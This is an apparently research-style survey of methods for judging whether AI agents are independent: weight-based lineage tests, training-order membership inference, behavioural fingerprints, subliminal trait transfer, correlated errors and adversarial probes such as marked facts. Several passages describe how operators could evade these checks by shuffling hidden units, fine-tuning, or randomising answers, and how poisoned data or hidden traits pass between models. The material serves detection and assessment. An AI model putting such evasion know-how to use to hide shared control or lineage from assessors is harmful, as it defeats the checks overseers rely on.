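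Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, trained a model at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance to identify Sybil addresses. The model's inputs are the times when each address first received money for fees, made a transaction and joined a qualifying activity, along with the amounts and pattern of transfers up to two steps away. A common sign of a farmer is a star pattern, in which one central address sends similar sums to many others that do little else. The data covered 193,701 addresses, including 23,240 that Binance had labelled as Sybils. Of the addresses the model flagged, 94% had that label, and it flagged 92% of all labelled addresses.

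These figures measure agreement with Binance's labels, which may be wrong. Binance picked out suspicious addresses through clustering and manual analysis, then took back their rewards. It labelled an address a Sybil if the owner did not appeal or lost the appeal. An honest owner might not bother to appeal over a small reward, and any farmer the initial search missed would count as honest. The model could therefore score well partly by reproducing that search's mistakes. Liu and colleagues themselves criticise earlier clustering methods because nobody can verify their results.

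Without ground truth, researchers can also treat the same clue in opposite ways. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders because they considered them ordinary infrastructure, while Liu and colleagues kept payments that contracts distributed to many addresses, which they considered a common sign of Sybils. Both choices are reasonable, since a contract may be distributing money to a platform's customers or to one farmer's accounts.

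Even with perfect labels, the results might not hold in another population. About 12% of the addresses in the Binance data were labelled Sybils. If the test data had the same mix, the model wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the honest addresses. With the same error rates in a population with 1% Sybils, only about 55% of flagged addresses would be Sybils. Operators can also change their behaviour, and they can easily tell an agent to wait a random number of days before its first transaction.

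A platform could get better evidence by secretly planting fleets and measuring how many the detector finds. It would also need a group of agents with verified, separate operators to see how often the detector merges them by mistake. But planted fleets would use only tricks the testers thought of, so the detector would probably do worse against real operators.

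## Testing for shared training lineage

Two agents with different operators, servers and wallets can still run descendants of the same model, so they may share its flaws. Product names don't reliably show lineage, because a company can take an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), train it a little further and sell it under a new name.

Several tests can detect shared training lineage. How much they prove depends on whether the assessor has both models' weights, can only send queries, or has only text written by an agent.

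### Comparing two sets of weights

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights, while one who fine-tunes starts with the weights of an existing trained model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models are related. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test may reject, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent, which is true if the models started from separate random initialisations.

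It isn't enough to measure how similar the weights are, because the assessor also needs to know how similar two unrelated models would be. In principle, one could find out by training the first model hundreds of times from new random numbers, but that would be far too expensive. Zhu and colleagues found a cheap substitute:

1. Each layer of the first model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small intermediate calculations. Their order is arbitrary. Reordering them, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged.
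2. The assessor shuffles the units at random to make a permuted copy. A random initialisation is equally likely to produce any order, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. Training could therefore just as easily have produced the copy as the original.
3. The assessor makes 99 such copies and measures how similar the second model is to the original and to each copy.
4. If the models are unrelated, the original has only a 1% chance of being the closest of the 100. If the second model is a fine-tune of the first, it has inherited the order of the units, so the original will be much closer than any copy.

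The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. With 99 copies it cannot fall below 0.01. To get smaller values without making more copies, Zhu and colleagues match the hidden units directly. An algorithm pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random, but if one is a fine-tune of the other, most units pair with the unit in the same position. In a layer of only ten units, a random pairing would put all ten in their original places about once in 3.6 million attempts. Real layers have thousands of units, so even partial agreement is very unlikely to be luck. The test converts the agreement in each layer into a p-value and then combines the p-values across layers.

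Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. According to the models' documentation, 69 pairs were dependent, and the tests detected all 69. With the matching method, the p-values were around 10^−308 or less, too small for the software to represent. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was then trained on another 750 billion tokens (words and word fragments), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

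Such tiny p-values are useful when an assessor compares many models. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, and if nearly all were unrelated, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 250 false links. The assessor can instead set the threshold at one in a billion and still detect dependent pairs as clear as these.

### When someone has altered the weights

The p-value is exact even if the assessor doesn't trust the provider of the second model, so a very low value is strong evidence that the two models are related. A high value is much weaker evidence that they are unrelated, because an operator can fine-tune a model and then shuffle its hidden units, which takes little effort and doesn't change how the model behaves. Shuffling removes the inherited order that the test relies on, so the test no longer detects the relationship.

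Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which looks for a relationship that shuffling cannot easily break. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, each computed with a different weight matrix. Anyone who reorders the units must reorder both matrices in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test matches the two models' units using the first matrix, matches them again using the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. They agree if one model is a disguised fine-tune of the other, even though its units are no longer in their original order, but only by chance if the models are unrelated.

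This version also works on models of different sizes and designs. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It still detected a fine-tune of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 main processing layers with a new layer trained from scratch to imitate the original.

The tradeoff is that the p-values are no longer exact. On the 141 independent pairs, they were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. This is reassuring, but 141 pairs drawn from 21 models are too few to show that false alarms are rarer than, for example, one in a thousand. It is also impossible to list every way of disguising a model, and Zhu and colleagues describe the adversary they simulated as only "somewhat strong".

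Neither test can show whether one model is a fine-tune of the other or both descend from a common ancestor. The difference usually doesn't affect a count of lineages, because the two models share an origin either way, but someone trying to prove theft would need to know it.

### Traces of the training order

Many agents run on models whose weights are not public. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, test such models by using the fact that language models remember passages they saw late in training slightly better than those they saw early.

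An assessor who suspects that an agent's model descends from a known base model can test this with a sample of passages from the base model's training data and a record of when each one appeared in training. The assessor measures how probable the suspect model makes each passage and checks whether later passages tend to be more probable. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model could reproduce the order only by chance. The shuffling therefore gives the test an exact p-value, whatever the data contain. A model that another developer trained on the same passages in a different order will pass as independent.

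The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a million passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.001, so 0.01 would be ten times the noise. Some passages are also easier than others for any model to predict. Subtracting the scores of an unrelated reference model removes much of this variation and has cut the number of queries needed by a factor of ten.

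Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers published the training order. The base models had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 10^−8, or one in 100 million, in all but six cases. Three of the clearest failures were small Pythia fine-tunes that had become much worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text. An operator could presumably evade the test by damaging a model in this way, but would then have to use the damaged model.

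The test also found an error in the public record of a widely used Pythia model. The model was supposedly trained on a deduplicated version of the data, but its memorization matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10^−60. Nobody had an obvious reason to lie about this, so an assessor should not assume that even an honest developer's account of a model's lineage is correct.

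When a service returns only text and no probabilities, an assessor can estimate the probabilities by checking how often the model continues a passage correctly. One attempt at each of 3 million passages was enough to produce a p-value of 0.00016 on an OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

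### When there is only text

An assessor who cannot query an agent may still have its posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods of testing for shared lineage from text alone. The one that requires less computation searches for short runs of words that the text shares with the training data, and checks whether the matches come disproportionately from late in training. It needs at least several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most agents will ever post. They suggest that the method could instead estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from one model's descendants. That would be useful for a site like Moltbook, where the question is often whether one model dominates.

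The method that takes more computation needs only a few hundred tokens of the suspect text. The assessor starts from a version of the base model saved near the end of its training and repeats the rest of the training several times, with the data in a different order each time. If the suspect text came from the original model, it should be more probable under the original than under the retrained copies. In experiments on very small models, 320 tokens were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001.

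Results on larger models were less consistent. With 640 tokens from OLMo 2 models, the median p-value was about 0.006 at 1 billion parameters and 0.001 at 7 billion, but a quarter of trials gave p-values above 0.14 and 0.06 respectively. The researchers had only two retrained copies for comparison, which made the results more erratic. In the small models, the test also lost its power after the suspect model was fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training run used. An agent's operator could easily do that much fine-tuning for ordinary commercial reasons.

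All these versions need the original training order, which the developers of commercial models rarely publish.

### Black-box methods

Other methods need no training data and look for distinctive behaviour that a model passes on to its descendants. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) borrows an idea from scholars of old manuscripts, who work out which copy descends from which from the variants they share. Stemma gives a base model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 for which the model prefers the same wrong answer by a wide margin, whatever order the options are in, and an unrelated model rarely chooses that answer. The assessor then puts these 40 questions to the suspect model, in four different orders, and counts how often it chooses the same wrong answer.

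In one example, a chat version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its base model on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen model agreed on 10. The gap was smaller on 40 random questions, where the chat version agreed on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

Zhang and colleagues tested 56 public models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, in 770 pairs of a source and a suspect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related ones. In a second experiment, where the suspects had different system prompts, search tools or sampling settings, it detected 93.5%. An operator therefore probably cannot hide a model's lineage just by giving an agent a new persona.

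Zhang and colleagues exclude deliberate evasion from their tests. They assume that an operator may know the general method but doesn't adapt the model to defeat it. All the questions come from MMLU, a public exam for language models, so an operator could train an agent to answer such questions differently. Private questions would make this harder.

Reported accuracy can depend heavily on the set-up, as an older method shows. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which searches for strange prompts that make a base model slightly more likely to output one randomly chosen word than another. Models descended from that base model tend to keep these biases. Hu and colleagues report that, in tests on five base models and about 700 variants, LLMPrint detected most descendants with almost no false alarms and outperformed a rival method called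 LLMmap.

Zhang and colleagues got very different results. LLMPrint was barely better than chance at telling related pairs from unrelated ones, and LLMmap did better than LLMPrint. The format of the prompts probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues took the fingerprints of basic models from plain text, then questioned many of the suspect models through a chat format, as a user would. When they used plain text for both, a third method, Model Provenance Testing, which had also been close to chance, ranked the pairs slightly better overall than Stemma did. Stemma still detected more related pairs when they allowed only 1% false alarms. Before trusting any of these methods, an assessor should try it on models of known lineage, through the same kind of interface that the agents use.

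A model can also have more than one ancestor if developers fine-tuned it in several stages or made it by merging two models. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare the target model's outputs with those of each candidate ancestor. If one candidate is significantly closer than the rest, they move it to the set of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the remaining candidates until none is significantly closer than the others.

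The benchmark had 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases, and the set it returned had 2.1 members on average, so it rarely included an unrelated model. At a 95% confidence level, the set is mathematically guaranteed to contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time once the number of prompts is large enough. But the test measures similarity, so the guarantee means little if an ancestor's outputs are no closer to the target's than an unrelated model's are. The benchmark also used popular public models with declared origins, which are easier to test than models whose operators have tried to hide where they came from.

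Merged models also complicate a count of lineages. If model C is a merger of A and B, it depends on both, but A and B may be independent of each other. Grouping every connected pair would still put all three in one lineage. To measure resistance to a shared flaw, it would be more accurate to check which agents would inherit a flaw from each base model.

### Models that share data or a teacher

Zhu and colleagues treat only the random starting weights as a source of dependence. Their test therefore counts two models as independent even if developers trained both on the same data, or trained one on the other's output. They checked the first case with two models that had the same design and data but different starting weights and data order, and found no dependence, which is correct by their definition.

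This definition is too narrow for an assessor worried about a shared flaw. If an attacker has planted false documents in a popular dataset, both models will have learned from them. Two agents running on these models would pass the weight test but could still fail in the same way.

Distillation means training one model on another's output. The student model may learn from the teacher's finished text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Developers often use distillation to make a cheaper version of a large model. If the student starts from its own random weights, the weight test will not detect its link to the teacher. Opinions, factual errors and security holes can pass to the student openly in the training text.

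Traits can also pass through text that seems unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiments. The researchers gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on these sequences, which never mentioned cats. The student was sometimes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model.

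An assessor who read every line of such training data would find only numbers. The effect can also carry over into images. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained a student model on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When the student processed the prompts for an image generator, the generator drew cats more often than it did with the original model.

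### Why common origin matters for hidden traits

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the common origin of the teacher and the student. In a simplified version of their argument, the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has weights *θ* + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its preference for cats. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output changes with each weight. A small training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by *ηJᵀJ*Δ, where *η* is the step size. The part of this change along Δ is proportional to |*J*Δ|², which cannot be negative.

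Training a student to copy the teacher on any subject, even numbers, can move the student's weights towards those that gave the teacher its preference for cats, and never moves them away. If the student had started from different random weights, the teacher's weight change, Δ, would have no particular meaning for it, and the argument would not apply. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

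Later evidence suggests that a common origin makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models as teachers and students. They trained each student on number sequences from a teacher with a favourite animal, then measured how much more likely the student became to name that animal. As controls, they trained other students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students scored above every control and the median increase among those students.

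| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the 14% in the last row is well above the roughly 4% that chance would rarely have exceeded. But these students came from a search over many training settings, so the figures are better evidence that transfer can happen between unrelated models than that it usually does. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models. A Qwen student chose cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats, and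 1.2% afterward. The results for dogs and tigers were similar.

Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

They also found that the signal can be simple. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that came up equally often but had no other pattern, the Pythia students still acquired between 40% and 92% of the preference, while the OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Filtering suspicious words out of the training data would not remove this kind of signal.

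Subliminal learning is strongest between models that share their starting weights, which the weight test would already have linked. It is weak or absent between models with separate origins, but ordinary distillation can still pass on anything that appears openly in the text. Suppose a shopkeeper trains an agent on conversations with a rival's agent, after deleting anything that looks undesirable. If both agents run on the same base model, the new one may pick up hidden traits despite the deletions. If they run on unrelated models, the new one will probably pick up mainly what the shopkeeper left in, and the weight test will not link them.

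### Separate models that behave alike

Tests of behaviour can also mistake separately trained models for related ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the similarity measure from Model Provenance Testing to two Pythia models that came from separate training runs on almost the same data. The two models agreed on 79.8% of the test prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tune on only 77.1%. Taken at face value, the result would have indicated that the two models were related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

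Treating two models as related because they learned from nearly the same documents is a false merge if the assessor wants to know whether someone copied the weights, but it may be right if the concern is a flaw in the training data. The method cannot distinguish these kinds of relationship, so an assessor should record common weights, common data and distillation separately. Only common weights have a test with exact p-values. For the other two, the assessor mostly has to rely on what developers disclose and any similarities found in behaviour.

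### What an assessor can do about closed models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights and training data of their leading models private, so outsiders cannot run the strongest tests on them. Black-box methods still help when a closed product may descend from an open model. With Stemma, for instance, an investigator needs detailed access only to the suspected ancestor and can query the product through its ordinary interface. Stemma cannot show whether two closed models descend from a third model that nobody outside its developer has seen.

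**Disclosure.** The simplest option is to ask the developer which base model it used, what data it trained on and whether it distilled another model. An honest answer could settle all three questions. But the developer may not want to admit to using a competitor's output, and may keep quiet about its data because of copyright claims. The developer can also be mistaken, as the mislabelled Pythia model shows.

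Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish the training order of only those documents it is willing to reveal, such as Wikipedia articles. An assessor could then run the training-order test on other companies' models. Since a developer could publish a false order to hide its model's descendants, the assessor should first run the test on the developer's own model. If that model shows no trace of the order, the order is probably false or the sample is too small.

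An independent evaluator could run the weight tests under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. This would give much better evidence than a questionnaire. However, comparing two companies' models requires both companies to cooperate. With five companies there are ten pairs to compare, and a single refusal leaves four of them untested. The evaluator would also need access to training records to find common data or distillation, because the weight tests don't cover either. A company might also show the evaluator one model and serve customers another.

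Attestation by secure hardware can help confirm that a server has loaded the same model that an evaluator examined. When the server loads a model, the hardware computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and signs it with a key built into the chip. Anyone who has the hash of the examined model can check whether the two match.

A matching hash is strong evidence that two agents run exactly the same model. Different hashes provide almost no evidence about lineage, because even light fine-tuning changes the hash as much as switching to an unrelated model would. Each new version would therefore need its own examination, or at least a signed record of how the developer made it from the old one. The server must also sign each answer to tie it to the attested model. Otherwise, an agent could load one model for inspection and send its real work to another. The scheme also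 depends on the chip's key staying secret, which is harder to guarantee when the operator has physical access to the chip.

If the lineage of some closed models remains unknown, the assessor can calculate the effective number of lineages twice, assuming first that those models are unrelated to any others and then that they all belong to the largest known lineage. Suppose that four of ten equally active agents run on descendants of one open model, three run on descendants of another, and three run on different closed models of unknown lineage. If the closed models are unrelated to one another and to the open ones, the effective number of lineages is 3.6. If all three descend from the first open model, the number falls to 1.7.

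## Testing whether agents behave independently

An analyst who cannot inspect two agents' weights or trace their operators can still ask both the same questions and check whether they are wrong together more often than their accuracies predict. This is more informative than counting how often they agree, which would be misleading because competent agents often agree by both being right.

### Measuring shared mistakes

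Suppose agents A and B each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 900 right.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two agents each got 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and they agree on 92% of the questions. This agreement is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks, because two unrelated agents with the same accuracy would agree on about 82%, mostly because both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The shared mistakes are much stronger evidence. Both agents are wrong on 60 questions, whereas if their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.

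Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the fraction of questions on which both agents are right or both are wrong, and *c*_exp is the fraction expected from independent agents with the same accuracies. In the example, *k* is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A value of 0 means that the agents are right or wrong together as often as independent agents would be, and 1 means that they always are.

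If a question has more than two options, two agents can choose different wrong answers, which error consistency treats as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts only identical answers as agreement, and assumes that independent agents would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose the questions in the table had four options, and A and B chose the same wrong one on 45 of the 60 questions that both got wrong. They would agree on 90.5% of the questions, compared with 81.3% expected if they were independent, and CAPA would be 0.49. When the probabilities that models assign to each option are available, CAPA uses those instead of the final answers, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

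Unrelated agents can also share mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose every agent gets half of 100 hard questions wrong, and its other 50 mistakes fall at random among the remaining 900. Two unrelated agents would then share about 28 mistakes, instead of the 10 expected if all their mistakes fell at random across the 1,000 questions.

Whether to correct for question difficulty depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who relies on agreement to find the right answer has no reason to correct for it, because shared mistakes do the same harm whether they come from hard questions or copied weights. But someone looking for a hidden operator should compare the suspects with agents known to have separate operators, because those agents find the same questions hard.

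The choice can change the result substantially. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unfamiliar quantities. Within one run of one model, repeated estimates of the same quantity varied almost independently, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59 across all the quantities, because the models tended to misjudge the same quantities in the same direction.

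### What separate development achieves

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two universities wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

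Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests. The programs were very reliable, with 23 succeeding on more than 99.9% of the tests and six of those never failing. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed at once. The paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 tests with shared failures.

Using two universities did not prevent common faults. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault that Knight and Leveson found involved programs from both. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are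 harder than others, so people who have never met make mistakes on the same parts.

Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that critics had misdescribed their work. Later results with AI agents point in the same direction as the original results.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs in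 which the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the total, and any two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because a majority of their members failed on the same inputs.

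Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

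An operator's agents are likely to fail together if they all run on one model, and switching some of them to other models only partly solves the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different vendors' names are weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on common base models, and evaluate their models on the same tests.

### Correlated errors in language models

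*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison so far. It is the source of the earlier figure that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, on which random mistakes would match a third of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

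Agents that share more wrong answers than random guessing would produce may still be independent, because a plausible wrong answer can mislead agents that have nothing in common. Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. Such a result is a good reason to run the lineage tests from the previous section.

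Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, that figure would have been about 0.3%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of shared mistakes, because competent firms would also reject the same unsuitable applicants.

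Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that CAPA was higher among the more accurate ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. Ten judges based on older open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5, were right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

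Each of these three models made only about 30 mistakes, so the estimated correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68. Mistakes in the reference answers could also explain part of the correlation. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, independent judges that were right 96% of the time would appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that changing reference answers at random barely affected the correlation among the ten open-weight judges, but those judges make many more mistakes, so the check is weak evidence about the three stronger models.

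Using models from different providers also made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a more specialised subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Shared mistakes only partly explain why the vote did worse than the best model, because the vote also gave weak models as much influence as strong ones.

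In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older system, so this result is weaker evidence about current models.

### Turning correlation into a count

An analyst can convert the average correlation into a number of independent agents. Suppose *m* agents make errors with the same variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + *r*(*m* − 1)) / *m*. The average error of *n* independent agents would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives:

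*n* = *m* / (1 + *r*(*m* − 1))

This correlation-adjusted count differs from the effective number in earlier sections, which depends on shares. If 20 agents have an average correlation *r* of 0.5, they count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 independent agents. As more agents join, the count approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 it can never exceed 2.

| Models | Number of answers combined | Error correlation | Adjusted count |
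|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Forecasting models | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Small models making Fermi estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Using the unadjusted number can make weak evidence look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of responses and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In 28% of the samples for one category of task, the preference was significant when each vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each pair of responses counted as a single observation.

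The adjusted count does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open-weight ones and got a count of 3.8, and the majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three models with a count of 1.4 did better, at 93.3%. The count is therefore useful for judging how much independent evidence the agents provide, not for choosing the most accurate panel.

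The average correlation also does not show how the dependence is distributed. Suppose ten of 20 agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, while the other ten are independent. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.24, and the adjusted count is 3.6. But an analyst who identified the copies could count them as one agent, leaving 11 independent agents. If every pair had a correlation of 0.24 instead, the adjusted count would still be 3.6, but there would be no copies to merge.

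Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all the agents in a population fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers can succeed on those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate depends on so few problems.

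### Adversarial tests

An operator can deliberately lower the measured correlation. Suppose 20 copies of an agent are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and always make the same mistakes, so their adjusted count is 1. If the operator makes each copy reverse a random tenth of its answers, the correlation falls to 0.39 and the count rises to 2.4. The copies' accuracy drops to 82%, which the operator may accept.

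An analyst who suspects this kind of preparation can design tests around what a hidden operator would find hard to imitate.

An analyst can test whether agents are independent by privately asking each one to choose among many equally good answers, such as possible names for a new shop. Agents with separate operators should usually choose differently. Since copies of one model often make the same choices, the analyst should also test agents that run on the same model as the suspected agents but are known to have separate operators. If those agents choose the same name 5% of the time and the suspects do so 40% of the time, the suspects probably share something besides a model, such as instructions or memory.

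If the suspected agents choose different names, the analyst learns only that they share no obvious habit. An operator can easily prepare for the test by giving each copy a different personality or telling it to pick at random, so the test is most useful against operators who do not expect it.

A related experiment shows how similar reasoning can look like coordination. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource. If they all made the same choice, they all lost the round. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the others were language models. Agents based on larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and those based on smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had chosen at random with a suitable probability, the overload rate would have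 been 26% or 31%, depending on the group.

Mori and Johnson argue that agents reasoning in the same way about the same history can begin to act alike. The groups were very small, and the comparison between larger and smaller models did not control for every difference in the set-up. But the experiment shows why an analyst should not treat failure on a test of independence as proof that the agents share an operator.

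The analyst can tell one agent a **marked fact**, a harmless invented detail that the others could not guess or look up, and then check whether other agents use it. For example, a market could tell one buyer's agent that a fictional supplier has an office at 14 Tarn Lane, and later ask all the agents for the supplier's address. If another agent answers "14 Tarn Lane", information has passed between them. If the market gave each agent a different address, it could also see where the information came from.

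The leak might come from a shared memory, a common operator, or an ordinary conversation between agents with different operators. If nothing leaks, the agents may still be copies with separate memories. An operator who expects the test can keep the memories separate or tell its agents never to repeat private information, but the agents then lose much of the benefit of working together. Mapmakers have long used invented streets to detect copying, but their experience doesn't show how often honest agents would pass on what they hear, so the method is best treated as a proposal when applied to agents.

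**Opposed incentives.** The analyst offers one agent a reward for a legitimate action that costs another agent more than the reward. Suppose agents A and B have each put down a deposit, and the market offers A $10 for reporting a real fault in B's work. A correct report costs B $30. An independent operator of A gains $10 by reporting, while an operator of both agents would lose $20.

If A reports the fault, that is evidence that A has a separate operator. But an operator secretly controlling both identities can pass by accepting the $20 loss, and might do so if the identities are worth thousands of dollars. If A stays silent, the explanation could be common control, collusion, fear of retaliation, or a model trained to avoid conflict. Competition authorities use a similar incentive when they offer leniency to the first cartel member that reports the others. Researchers would need to test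 whether it can reveal common control of agents, using operators whose relationships are known.

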